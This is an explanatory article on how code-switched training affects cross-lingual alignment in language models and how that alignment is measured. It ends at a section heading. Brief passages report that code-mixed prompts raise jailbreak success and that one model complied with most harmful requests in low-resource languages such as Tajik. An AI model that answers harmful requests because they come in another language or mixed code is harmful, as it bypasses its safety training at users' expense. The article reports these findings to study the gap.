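# Whether code-switched training aligns a language model's internal representations across languages

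## What does it mean for a model to align languages?

Code-switching means mixing two or more languages in the same sentence or passage. Multilingual people do it constantly, in messages, on social media and at home. Code-switched training means training a language model on such text, which much of the literature calls "code-mixed". Developers usually produce the mixed text artificially. They hope that training on it will bring the model's internal representations of different languages closer together, so that what the model learns in one language carries over to the others. They rarely want the model to mix languages itself.

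Researchers call this closeness cross-lingual alignment. In AI, "alignment" also has a better-known meaning, which is making a system behave as people want. Both meanings are relevant to the practical question of whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in, say, Tajik.

### Hidden states, encoders and decoders

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector using the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings". A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. The small models that Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* have 12 layers, and each hidden state has 768 numbers.

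Texts with related meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. To compare whole sentences, researchers need a single vector for each, which they often get by averaging the hidden states of the sentence's tokens. They then compute the cosine similarity of two sentences' vectors, which depends only on the angle between the vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. Researchers usually test on parallel sentences, which are translations of one another. Rooryck's group, for example, used 997 sentences from a public collection called FLORES+, each in English, Dutch and Chinese.

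Language models come in two main designs, encoders and generative decoders. An encoder processes a whole text at once and passes its hidden states to another component, typically a small classifier called the "prediction head", which outputs a label. The best-known multilingual encoders are mBERT and XLM-R. Google trained mBERT, which has 12 layers, on the Wikipedia pages of 104 languages with one shared vocabulary of word pieces. XLM-R is a later encoder of the same type. A generative decoder, the design used in chatbots, generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token from the ones before it.

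In *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser (2024) surveyed work from 2019 to 2023 and found that the vast majority of alignment methods targeted encoders, chiefly the two just named. Alignment is harder to locate in a decoder than in an encoder, where the obvious place to look is the output. A decoder has no boundary between the part that processes the input and the part that produces the answer, so there is no obvious layer at which its languages should be closest.

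### Why anyone wants languages to align

The practical motive for aligning languages is a shortage of labelled data. Suppose a company building a voice assistant has thousands of hand-labelled requests in English but none in Spanish or Thai. The labels mark "wake me at seven" as a request to set an alarm and "will it rain tomorrow" as a request for a forecast. The company trains the model on the English requests, then uses it on Spanish and Thai ones without further training. This is called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, which means performing a task in a language for which the model had no training examples of that task.

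The example is close to a real benchmark. *Attention-Informed Mixed-Language Training for Zero-shot Cross-lingual Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Liu, Winata and colleagues, 2019) used a dataset of alarm, reminder and weather requests in English, Spanish and Thai, in which the model has to pick the speaker's intent from 12 possibilities. *CoSDA-ML* (Qin, Ni and colleagues, 2020) reports that transfer is uneven. After training on English alone, mBERT identified the intent correctly for 73.7% of the Spanish requests but only 28.2% of the Thai ones. A plausible explanation is that Spanish sentences get hidden states near those of their English counterparts and Thai sentences do not, so a prediction head fitted to English transfers poorly to Thai. Accuracy figures alone cannot establish this, however.

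### What code-switched text looks like

Rooryck and colleagues built a corpus with both main forms of mixing. Here is an English sentence from the corpus, with the same sentence after word-level switching into Dutch. The last row shows the result of applying the recipe for sentence-level switching to the original sentence, with another English sentence added for context.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
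| Monolingual | Rondo is a town in the US state of Arkansas. |
| Word-level | Rondo is a dorp in de VS staat Arkansas. |
| Sentence-level | Rondo is een dorp in de Amerikaanse staat Arkansas. It lies in Lee County. |

In the word-level version, English is the matrix language, which supplies the grammar and most of the words, and Dutch is the embedded language, which writers or programs insert. The instructions for making this corpus were to change roughly 25 to 45% of the content words. Sentence-level switching translates about half the sentences in a document in full, so each sentence stays in one language. Dutch is easy to pair with English because the two languages share some words, such as "is" and "in" in the table. English and Chinese share no such words and use different scripts.

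Developers use mixed text at three stages. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict tokens in a huge amount of unlabelled text. Continued pretraining gives an existing model more unlabelled text, often to improve its ability in a particular language. Fine-tuning trains the model on examples of a task, such as the labelled alarm requests, or on instructions paired with good answers.

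Developers commonly make code-switched text in one of two ways. In dictionary replacement, a program swaps some words of a monolingual sentence for translations from a bilingual dictionary, without checking that they suit the context. The other method is to prompt a language model to rewrite a passage in a mix of languages. This generally gives more natural results, but the output needs checking.

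Training a model on mixed text differs from prompting a finished model with it. Mixed prompts often do harm. *A Two-Way Street* (Mazumder and Anil, 2026), a survey of research on code-mixing, cites an experiment by Banerjee and colleagues in which attacks on a model's safety training succeeded 9% of the time with monolingual inputs and 69% of the time with code-mixed ones. This is evidence about how models handle unusual input, but it does not show what happens to a model's English or Hindi after training on a mixture of the two.

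### Weak and strong alignment

Cross-lingual alignment is the degree to which texts with the same meaning in different languages have similar hidden states. Hämmerl and colleagues distinguish two standards for judging this similarity. In the notation used here, *u<sub>i</sub>* is the vector of an English sentence, *v<sub>i</sub>* is the vector of its Dutch translation, and *s* is the similarity between two vectors.

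Weak alignment holds when the translation is closer to the English sentence than any other Dutch sentence in the collection is:

*s*(*u<sub>i</sub>*, *v<sub>i</sub>*) > *s*(*u<sub>i</sub>*, *v<sub>j</sub>*) for every *j* ≠ *i*.

Strong alignment requires in addition that the translation be closer than any unrelated sentence in English itself:

*s*(*u<sub>i</sub>*, *v<sub>i</sub>*) > *s*(*u<sub>i</sub>*, *u<sub>j</sub>*) for every *j* ≠ *i*.

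In an invented example, "The dog is asleep" has a similarity of 0.70 to its Dutch translation, "De hond slaapt", 0.55 to the Dutch for "The train is late", and 0.80 to "The train is late" in English. The pair passes the weak test because 0.70 is higher than 0.55, but it fails the strong one because the unrelated English sentence scores higher than the translation. In such a model, sharing a language raises similarity more than sharing a meaning does, but a search among only Dutch sentences would still find the right translation.

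Strong alignment is hard to reach because the model has to represent two languages in much the same shape. Languages differ in their grammar and in how they divide up concepts, and their training texts usually differ in subject and amount. Forcing the shapes to match may also discard information that the model needs. For example, strongly aligned representations can lead a decoder to answer in the wrong language. Hämmerl and colleagues therefore doubt that strong alignment should be a main goal.

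The survey also offers a second view of alignment, which explains why transfer works as often as it does. A prediction head can rely on the directions in a vector that matter for the task and ignore those that mainly mark the language. If "request to set an alarm" shows up along the same direction in English and Spanish, a head trained on English will work in Spanish, even if the full vectors are far apart. Strong alignment would guarantee that the head can find such directions, but they can also exist without it. The survey cites 2023 work by Gaschi and colleagues in which strong alignment correlated with better transfer on classification tasks, but the correlation doesn't establish whether the alignment was necessary.

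### One claim, three links

The idea that mixed text aligns languages is older than mBERT. *A Survey Of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Models* (2017) describes methods from 2014 and 2015 that put two languages into one corpus and merged words with their translations or swapped one for the other. These methods trained static word vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every context. *Minimally-Constrained Multilingual Embeddings via Artificial Code-Switching* (Wick, Kanani and Pocock, 2016) already claimed, as later work does, that the mixed corpus gave the vectors a structure common to several languages, and that this let a model trained in one language work in others, with up to 80% of the accuracy of models trained on target-language data. Liu and colleagues applied the technique to dialogue systems in 2019, mainly to help a model work despite the imperfect alignment it started with.

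The claim that code-switched training aligns languages goes back to Qin and colleagues (2020) for fine-tuning a multilingual encoder on augmented data, meaning training examples altered by a program to add variety. They argued that mixing the contexts of words from many languages leads mBERT to align all of those languages with English in a single round of training. *Alternating Language Modeling for Cross-Lingual Pre-Training* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) applied the mixing during pretraining instead.

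Surveys have since repeated the claim. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (2025) lists better cross-lingual alignment among the benefits of code-switched data. A survey by Mazumder and Anil counts 87 papers that use mixed text to improve a model on the languages in the mixture, 67 of which insert such text into training. The survey concludes that the mixing works as an alignment signal because each of the 67 puts words from two languages into one context. This is an inference from how the methods work, and a count of papers does not show whether a model's hidden states are aligned.

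The claim also bundles together three statements, any of which could be false while the others hold:

1. Code-switched training raises cross-lingual alignment.
2. Higher alignment raises the transfer of tasks from one language to another.
3. Higher alignment raises the transfer of refusal from one language to another.

Whether code-switched text raises alignment may depend on the languages. *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) compared bilingual models trained with and without code-switching. For English and Dutch, code-switching made the representations of translated sentences and single words much more similar. For English and Chinese, the effect on sentences was generally weaker, and only the models whose switching took account of parts of speech improved slightly on the baseline.

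It is hard to test whether alignment improves task performance, since better scores after code-switched training do not prove that alignment produced them. If "alarm" is replaced with its Thai equivalent in an English training request, the Thai word appears beside the correct label, and the model could benefit from that one word without any general change in how it represents Thai. Failures are ambiguous too. The experiments in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) mixed English and Arabic in 1% to 60% of pretraining documents, with a 1% to 50% chance of replacing each word. Knowledge from one language did not become available in the other at any setting. This can happen because the representations never aligned, or because they did and the model did not use the alignment. Distinguishing between these explanations requires examining the hidden states.

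Whether refusal transfers between languages matters because developers do much of their safety training in English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a known weakness in which a model may refuse a request in English but answer it after translation, especially into a language with little training data. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. That is a mid-sized open model from 2024, so the figures are no guide to the largest current systems, but the problem is not limited to that model. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), which introduces a dataset of refusals in 12 European languages, also concludes that safety training does not transfer reliably from English.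 *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that the useful things a model learned from safety training in well-resourced languages did not reliably carry over to other languages until the training data included them.

If code-switched training could close that gap, it would be a cheap remedy, because artificial mixed text costs far less than safety examples written by native speakers in a hundred languages. But evidence from ordinary tasks can't show whether it would work. A model can represent a harmful request in Tajik well enough to answer it and still fail to refuse it, and closer alignment might then improve the harmful answer along with all the others. Researchers have traced refusal largely to one direction in a model's hidden states, the average difference between the states for harmful requests and those for harmless ones. Two languages could be closely aligned by every general measure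 while harmful requests in one of them barely shift the hidden states along that direction.

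## How is alignment measured, and what can each measure miss?

To measure alignment, researchers run parallel sentences through a model, take one vector per sentence at some layer, and compute a score from the vectors. Several common scores capture different properties, so the same training can raise one and lower another. Whether code-switched training appears to improve alignment may therefore depend on the score used.

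### Cosine similarity and the cosine gap

Most scores start from a table of cosine similarities. Take *N* English sentences and their Dutch translations, with *u<sub>i</sub>* and *v<sub>i</sub>* again standing for the vectors of the *i*-th pair. The cosine similarity of English sentence *i* and Dutch sentence *j* is:

*s<sub>ij</sub>* = (*u<sub>i</sub>* · *v<sub>j</sub>*) / (‖*u<sub>i</sub>*‖ ‖*v<sub>j</sub>*‖)

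The dot product on top multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bars stand for a vector's length. Repeating the calculation for every pair of English and Dutch sentences gives an *N*-by-*N* table called the similarity matrix. The entries on its diagonal compare translations, and all the others compare unrelated sentences.

The simplest score is the average of the diagonal:

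mean cosine = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *s<sub>ii</sub>*

Cosine similarity between translations comes closest to the everyday idea of bringing languages together, but it leaves out how similar the model's representations are for sentences that aren't translations. The hidden states of language models tend to be anisotropic, meaning they crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions, so any two have a high cosine similarity, whatever the sentences mean.

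Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, checked how far this distorts the mean cosine. For each of more than a hundred languages, they computed the average cosine between English sentences and their translations, and between English sentences and unrelated ones. Languages with a high average for translations usually had a high average for unrelated sentences too, with a correlation between the two averages of 0.92 in Gemma 1 7B and 0.91 in Llama 1 7B. Del and Fishel, in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, found an extreme case in mBERT. When they represented each sentence by the marker token that mBERT adds at the start of a text, the cosine in the first five layers was close to 1 for both translations and random pairs.

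The cosine gap corrects for this by subtracting the average for unrelated pairs:

cosine gap = mean of *s<sub>ii</sub>* − mean of *s<sub>ij</sub>* over all *j* ≠ *i*

Researchers compute the second term in slightly different ways. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (Idris, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) subtracts the average of the whole matrix, including the diagonal. This multiplies the gap by 1 − 1/*N*, a negligible change for its 1,012 sentences. Rooryck and colleagues instead shuffle the Dutch sentences once, so that no English sentence keeps its own translation, and subtract the average cosine of these mismatched pairs.

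The gap is an average, so a few pairs with very high similarity can offset many translations that lie further apart than unrelated sentences do. Its size also depends on how widely a model spreads its vectors. If every cosine in a model lies between 0.95 and 1, the gap cannot exceed 0.05, even when each sentence is closest to its own translation. A gap of 0.03 in that model may reflect better alignment than a gap of 0.10 in a model with more widely spread vectors.

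### Translation retrieval

Translation retrieval ignores the size of the similarities and uses only their order. For each English sentence, a program looks for the Dutch sentence with the highest cosine and checks whether it is the translation. Precision at 1, or P@1, is the share of successes:

P@1 = (1/*N*) × the number of sentences *i* for which *s<sub>ii</sub>* > *s<sub>ij</sub>* for every *j* ≠ *i*

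P@1 measures how often the condition for weak alignment holds across a collection. Testing for strong alignment would also require comparisons with unrelated English sentences, and the similarity matrix does not contain those cosines. A model can therefore reach a P@1 of 100% even if its representations of English and Dutch sentences form two well-separated clusters.

P@1 also doesn't measure how much a translation wins or loses by. A translation that wins by 0.001 counts the same as one that wins by 0.5, and a translation in second place counts the same as one in last place. A partly aligned model can therefore look unaligned. In Rooryck and colleagues' models without code-switching, P@1 between English and Chinese was only about 5%, but the median translation ranked 105th out of 997, compared with around 499th by chance.

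An invented example shows how far the three scores can diverge. Suppose a model starts with a cosine of 0.30 for each of three translation pairs and 0.10 for every unrelated pair. After code-switched training, its similarity matrix looks like this:

| | Dutch 1 | Dutch 2 | Dutch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English 1 | **0.90** | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| English 2 | 0.88 | **0.90** | 0.91 |
| English 3 | 0.86 | 0.87 | **0.90** |

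The mean cosine of the translations (in bold) has tripled, from 0.30 to 0.90. But all six vectors have moved into a narrow cone, so the six unrelated pairs now average 0.88, and the cosine gap has fallen from 0.20 to about 0.02. The move also left English 1 closest to Dutch 2 and English 2 closest to Dutch 3. Only English 3 is still closest to its own translation, so retrieval P@1 has dropped from 100% to 33%.

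Hämmerl and colleagues advise normalising cosines by the average cosine in the space, which would have exposed the problem here. Translations scored 1.8 times the average of the whole matrix before training and 1.01 times afterwards.

Retrieval can succeed even when the gap is small, so the gap and P@1 are most useful together. If every translation had a cosine of 0.90 and every unrelated pair 0.88, the gap would again be 0.02, but P@1 would be 100%.

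### Hubs and the CSLS correction

Retrieval has another problem in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. Some vectors, known as hubs, are the nearest neighbours of many others. Vectors that are the nearest neighbours of none are called anti-hubs in *ADELT* (2023). If one Dutch sentence is a hub, searches from dozens of English sentences may all return it, even though it translates only one of them.

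*Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017) introduced a correction called cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS, which penalises vectors that are close to everything:

CSLS(*i*, *j*) = 2*s<sub>ij</sub>* − *r<sub>i</sub>* − *r′<sub>j</sub>*

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the average cosine between English sentence *i* and its *k* nearest Dutch sentences, and *r′<sub>j</sub>* is the average cosine between Dutch sentence *j* and its *k* nearest English ones. Researchers usually set *k* to 10. As *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Word Embedding by Multilingual Neural Language Models* (2018) points out, *r<sub>i</sub>* does not affect the ranking, because it is the same for every candidate, so the example below leaves it out. Suppose an English sentence has a cosine of 0.70 with its translation and 0.72 with a hub. The translation's average cosine with its ten nearest English sentences is 0.50,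 and the hub's is 0.68. The translation scores 1.40 − 0.50 = 0.90 and the hub scores 1.44 − 0.68 = 0.76, so the translation now ranks first.

CSLS can't fix every failure. With *k* = 2, it leaves P@1 at 33% on the three-pair matrix. Its benefit also varies by use. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* reports that CSLS significantly increases word translation accuracy, but ADELT's developers tested it for their system, which translates code between deep-learning frameworks, and decided against using it.

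P@1 with CSLS can overstate how well a model's representations support transfer, because CSLS corrects for hubs but a prediction head receives the hidden states uncorrected. Some researchers also report CSLS as a score in its own right, which is different from P@1 with CSLS. Idris and colleagues, for example, report the average corrected similarity of the true pairs.

### The MEXA score

P@1 depends on the direction of the search. English sentences may find their Dutch translations more often than Dutch sentences find their English ones. Idris and colleagues report one direction, from the language with training data to the language without, while Rooryck and colleagues average the two. Kargaran and colleagues set a stricter condition in their MEXA score, which counts a pair only if it succeeds both ways:

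MEXA = (1/*N*) × the number of pairs *i* for which *s<sub>ii</sub>* > *s<sub>ij</sub>* and *s<sub>ii</sub>* > *s<sub>ji</sub>* for every *j* ≠ *i*

A translation pair passes only if its cosine is the highest in both its row and its column. In the three-pair example, the score falls from 1 to 0. English 3 is closest to Dutch 3, but Dutch 3 is closer to English 2, so this pair fails too.

MEXA needs few sentences. In a random matrix for *N* sentences, a given diagonal entry has a 1 in 2*N* − 1 chance of being the highest in its row and column. Kargaran and colleagues calculate that, with 100 sentences, the probability of scoring at least 0.05 by chance is 0.00016. They compute MEXA at each layer and then take either the mean or the maximum over all layers. They always compare with English because they designed the score for models trained mostly on English text.

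Like P@1, MEXA depends only on the order of similarity scores, so it doesn't measure margins or strong alignment. Counting wins removes the effect of uniformly high cosines, but a hub can still score higher than a true translation in its row and turn a success into a failure. Kargaran and colleagues' argument that counting wins avoids the hub problem therefore seems only partly right.

### Comparing the shapes of two languages

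Another group of measures never compares an English vector with a Dutch one. They ask whether the sentences of each language stand in the same relations to one another. Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, comes from neuroscience, where, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, describe, researchers use it to compare brain areas, individuals and species. Applied to languages, it has two steps. The first is to compute the similarity of every pair of English sentences and, separately, of every pair of Dutch ones. The second is to correlate the two lists:

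RSA = correlation of *s*(*u<sub>i</sub>*, *u<sub>j</sub>*) with *s*(*v<sub>i</sub>*, *v<sub>j</sub>*) over all pairs *i* < *j*

Suppose "The dog is asleep" has a cosine of 0.90 with "The cat is asleep" and 0.50 with "The train is late", and the cat and train sentences have a cosine of 0.40. If the cosines for the Dutch translations are 0.70, 0.30 and 0.20, the correlation between the two sets of cosines is perfect, because each Dutch value is 0.20 lower than the English one. This is true even if the Dutch sentences lie far from the English ones in the space.

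Linear CKA, short for centered kernel alignment, is a close relative. It begins by subtracting the average English vector from all the English vectors and the average Dutch vector from all the Dutch ones. Let *K<sub>ij</sub>* be the dot product of English sentences *i* and *j* after this centring, and *L<sub>ij</sub>* the dot product of their Dutch translations. Then:

CKA = Σ *K<sub>ij</sub>L<sub>ij</sub>* / (√Σ *K<sub>ij</sub>*² × √Σ *L<sub>ij</sub>*²)

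The sums run over all *i* and *j*. The result is the cosine between the two tables of dot products, each read as one long list of numbers, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Papers often give the equivalent form ‖*Y*<sup>T</sup>*X*‖² / (‖*X*<sup>T</sup>*X*‖ ‖*Y*<sup>T</sup>*Y*‖), where the rows of *X* and *Y* are the centred vectors and the bars mean the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries.

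CKA stays the same if all the Dutch vectors are rotated together, scaled by a common factor, or shifted by the same amount. The shift has no effect because, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, centring removes differences between averages. For transfer, the insensitivity to rotation is the most serious problem. If the Dutch vectors were an exact copy of the English ones, but rotated to point in unrelated directions, CKA would be 1, yet translation retrieval would be at chance and a prediction head trained on English would fail on Dutch. A high CKA therefore shows that the two languages' vectors are arranged similarly, but a head trained on one language can transfer to the other only if the arrangements also lie in the same directions. RSA with cosines has the same weakness.

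CKA can also come out too high when a test has few sentences. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles, so both tables have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and they resemble each other whatever the sentences mean. For vectors made of *d* independent random numbers, the expected score on *N* sentences is roughly *d*/(*d* + *N*). With 768 numbers per vector, noise would score about 0.88 on 100 sentences and 0.44 on 997. The effect is smaller in real models, whose hidden states vary mainly along a limited number of directions, but still large enough to matter. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) is about this bias, and Idris and colleagues use an unbiased version of CKA.

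The distance between language centroids covers what the centring in CKA removes. A centroid is the average vector of a language's sentences:

centroid distance = ‖(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *u<sub>i</sub>* − (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *v<sub>i</sub>*‖

Some researchers measure the angle between the two languages' average vectors, or centroids, instead of the straight-line distance. Both scores depend only on the centroids, which can coincide even when no sentence lies near its translation. The straight-line distance halves if all of a model's vectors become half as long, although their arrangement hasn't changed. Centroids can also move apart while retrieval improves, as they did slightly for English and Dutch in Rooryck and colleagues' models.

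A related test trains a classifier to identify the language of a sentence from its vector. Poor accuracy suggests that the vectors contain little information about the language. Hämmerl and colleagues consider this an even stricter standard than strong alignment. A model can fail the test even if it represents meaning in directions shared across languages, because a few other directions may still encode the language.

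### Two uses of CKA

CKA can compare any two sets of vectors for the same examples. A study of cross-lingual alignment runs English sentences and their Dutch translations through one model and compares the two sets of hidden states. A high score means the model arranges the two languages similarly.

Kornblith and colleagues originally developed CKA to compare two networks on the same inputs, for instance to find out whether networks that start from different random numbers end up with similar representations. Cosine similarity can't answer this, because the twelfth number in one network's vectors has no particular relation to the twelfth number in another's. CKA avoids the problem by comparing relations between examples, and it works even if the networks' vectors have different lengths. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) describes using CKA to compare one network with itself under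 different parameters, such as those before and after further training.

The two uses are easy to confuse because both produce a CKA score between 0 and 1. If a developer compares a model before and after code-switched training and gets a CKA of 0.95 on English sentences and 0.60 on Thai ones, the training changed the representation of Thai much more than that of English. But Thai could have moved either towards English or away from it. To find out which, the developer would have to compute CKA between English and Thai within the old model and within the new one, then compare the two scores.

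Rooryck and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the vectors for the same words in two models, one trained with code-switched text and one without. The vectors were very similar at the input, differed most in the early layers, and became more similar again in later ones. This comparison helps locate where the mixed text affected the model, but their evidence about alignment comes from other tests, in which they compared languages within each model.

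### Why scores from different papers rarely compare

Two papers' scores on the same measure may not be comparable, because the papers may differ in which layer they use, how they turn a sentence into one vector, how many candidate sentences they include and where their test text comes from.

Alignment varies a great deal between layers of the same model. In Llama 3.1 8B, Kargaran and colleagues found that sentences cluster by language in the first and last layers and that languages mix in the middle. For English and Chinese in one set of code-switched models, Rooryck and colleagues report a P@1 of 61.4% averaged over layers 6 to 11, and 68% at the best layer. They chose that layer using the code-switched models and also used it for the models trained without code-switching. This gives code-switching a slight advantage, so averaging over layers fixed in advance is safer.

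Pooling means combining the hidden states of a sentence's tokens into one vector. Encoders suit plain averaging because each token's hidden state reflects the whole sentence. In a decoder, a token's state reflects only what came before it, so the first few tokens carry little information about the sentence, and a plain average gives them too much weight. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *From Neurons to Semantics*, and Kargaran and colleagues therefore use a weighted average, in which the *t*-th of *T* tokens gets the weight:

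*w<sub>t</sub>* = *t* / (1 + 2 + … + *T*)

A sentence can be represented by averaging its tokens' hidden states, with more weight on later tokens. In a sentence of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Another option is to use the last token alone, but this can misrepresent familiar text. Kargaran and colleagues found that Bible verses appeared, on average, in 92 times as many documents in one large training corpus as FLORES sentences did. They suspect that at the end of a memorised verse, the model's hidden state mainly reflects the next words of the passage.

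Different pooling methods helped produce opposite conclusions about mBERT. Singh and colleagues (2019) reported that its representations of different languages become less similar from layer to layer, while Muller and colleagues (2021) reported that they become more similar. Del and Fishel reproduced both results on similar data, using 10,000 sentence pairs for each of five languages paired with English. The 2019 paper represented each sentence by the marker token at its start and compared the representations with PWCCA, an index that finds weighted combinations of the numbers in one set of vectors that correlate with combinations in the other. The 2021 paper averaged all tokens and used CKA. Del and Fishel found that the languages appeared to diverge only when the marker token was combined with PWCCA, and that changing either choice reversed the trend. They sided with the 2021 paper, partly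 because the marker token was almost useless for finding translations in the early layers.

Retrieval gets harder as the number of candidates grows. Chance accuracy is 1/*N*, which is 1% for 100 sentences and 0.01% for 10,000, but a good model's score can fall by more than that difference suggests. If each unrelated sentence had a 0.1% chance of beating the true translation, independently of the others, P@1 would be about 91% with 100 candidates, 37% with 997, and nearly zero with 10,000. Real scores fall more slowly because some sentences are easy to match in a collection of any size. Some collections also contain decoys, which are sentences without a translation in the other language.

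The source of the text can matter even more. Huang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on FLORES-200 and Tatoeba. When they used English sentences to search for translations in well-resourced languages, P@1 was 90.1% on FLORES-200 but only 23.9% on Tatoeba. Searching in the opposite direction gave 88.6% and 54.7%. They attribute the difference between collections to Tatoeba's lack of variety, since many of its sentences have close neighbours in meaning that aren't translations. When they replaced hidden states with a record of which of the model's internal units were active, the 23.9% rose to 67.8% for the same model.

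MEXA scores also vary with the text and with how scores are combined across layers. For the same Llama model, Kargaran and colleagues report an average of 0.65 on FLORES-200 when they take the maximum over layers and 0.40 when they take the mean. On Bible verses, the averages are 0.42 and 0.21. The two collections cover somewhat different languages, which may explain part of the difference between them, but the maximum and mean for each collection are computed on the same text. Kargaran and colleagues say that scores are comparable between models only when the text and settings are the same.

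The usual settings in this literature are far from uniform:

| Work | Layer | Sentence vector | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooryck and colleagues | Average of layers 6–11 | Plain average | 997 |
| Idris and colleagues | Last | Plain average | 1,012 |
| Kargaran and colleagues | Mean or maximum over all | Weighted average or last token | 100 or 103 |
| Del and Fishel | Each layer separately | Marker token, first token or plain average | 10,000 |

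A P@1 of 60% in one row of this table does not necessarily indicate worse alignment than 80% in another, so the useful comparisons are between models that the same researchers tested in the same way.

### Why a before-and-after claim needs a control

Suppose a developer trains an existing model further on code-switched text, and P@1 rises from 40% to 60%. Some or all of that gain may come from the additional text the model has read in both languages, rather than from the mixing. To separate the two effects, the developer needs a control, a second copy of the original model that gets the same amount of additional training on the same documents without mixing. If the control reaches 55%, the mixing accounts for only 5 of the 20 points.

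The same reasoning applies to training from scratch. Rooryck and colleagues trained English–Dutch–Chinese models on mixed documents and compared them with models trained on the unmixed originals. When they shuffled the order of the documents, P@1 for English and Dutch was 88.8% in the code-switched models and 78.5% in the unmixed ones, so mixing accounted for only about 10 points of the score. They trained eight models of each kind from different random starting points, and the standard deviation of the scores was less than one point, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This would have been harder to judge from a single run of each kind.

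Matching the amount of text takes some care. Rooryck and colleagues built the mixed and control collections from the same source passages, and when a mixed passage failed their quality checks, they dropped its original from the control too. The two collections had almost the same number of words, but the mixed one came to 138.9 million tokens and the control to 135.0 million, because the switched passages broke into more word pieces. A difference of 3% is too small to explain a gain of 10 points, but collections matched by word count can still differ in token count. In fine-tuning, the equivalent precaution is to give both models the same number of training steps. If a developer adds mixed copies of the examples to the originals, the control model should be trained on the originals more often to compensate.

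Comparison with an unmixed control doesn't show which feature of the mixed text is responsible for a difference. Mixed text puts foreign words into sentences, but it also supplies translations, which might help in any form. Rooryck and colleagues therefore trained four more sets of models. Two sets each used text with one form of switching, word-level or sentence-level, to show what that form contributes on its own. A third used text with random foreign words scattered through some of it, to test whether it is enough for two languages to appear side by side. The fourth used unmixed documents, some followed by full translations, to test whether translations help without switching inside the text. These controls don't rule out every other explanation. Another language model wrote the switched passages, and Rooryck and colleagues acknowledge that its style may differ from that of the original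 text and may have affected their models' performance. One way to check would be to have the same language model paraphrase the documents without changing their language.

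## Why might mixing languages in a sentence bring their representations together?

In code-switched training, the model usually learns to predict words, as it would on ordinary text, without a separate objective for aligning languages, so any alignment is a by-product. The usual explanation is that mixing puts a word and its translation in the same contexts, and the model predicts those contexts better if it represents the two words similarly.

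### The same text after a word and its translation

A program that switches words at random might turn "The dog barked at the postman" into "The hond barked at the postman". A generative decoder predicts the third word from its hidden state after "dog" or "hond". Because the switch is random, the text after "hond" is the text that would have followed "dog", so both hidden states should lead to the same predictions.

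In the last layer, this has an exact consequence. The model stores an output vector *u<sub>w</sub>* for every token *w* in its vocabulary. (In this section, *u* refers to these vectors, not to the sentence vectors used earlier.) The model turns its final hidden state *h* into probabilities with the softmax formula:

P(*w* | *h*) = exp(*h* · *u<sub>w</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*v*</sub> exp(*h* · *u<sub>v</sub>*)

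Let *h* be the state after "The dog" and *h′* the state after "The hond". If the two states give every token the same probability, then for any two tokens *w* and *v*:

(*h* − *h′*) · (*u<sub>w</sub>* − *u<sub>v</sub>*) = 0

The difference between the states is therefore at right angles to every difference between output vectors. Rooryck and colleagues' models have a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens and 768 numbers per vector, so the differences between output vectors almost certainly span all 768 dimensions. If they do, *h* = *h′*, so equal predictions require equal final hidden states.

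This explanation applies to a single Dutch word in English text, but not to a whole Dutch sentence in a Dutch document. In a Dutch document, the model has to predict Dutch words, so its final hidden state can't match the one it computes for the English translation. Any alignment of whole sentences has to arise in earlier layers. This could happen because the model has only one input vector for "hond", and the layers that learn to treat "hond" like "dog" in English sentences also process it in Dutch ones. Switching languages between sentences may have a similar effect over longer stretches of text, since the model can use the content of a Dutch sentence to predict the English sentence after it.

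Encoders such as mBERT learn by filling gaps instead. A program picks 15% of the tokens and hides most of them, and the model predicts the originals from the words on both sides. In "The hond ___ at the postman", "hond" should be as useful as "dog" for predicting "barked". Gap-filling constrains the hidden states for "dog" and "hond" less tightly, because the model predicts at the gap and could reach the same prediction from different states for the two words.

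Dufter and Schütze (2020) tested a tighter version in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*. Standard training replaces a tenth of the tokens the model must predict with random words. They also replaced 30% of these tokens with near neighbours from another language, so the model might see "hond" and have to predict "dog". They pretrained models on English, German and Hindi Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned them on the English part of XNLI, a benchmark in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Compared with standard training, the replacements raised accuracy from 57% to 61% in German and from 45% to 54% in Hindi, while English accuracy fell from 75% to 74%.

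### What a fixed switching rate does to output vectors

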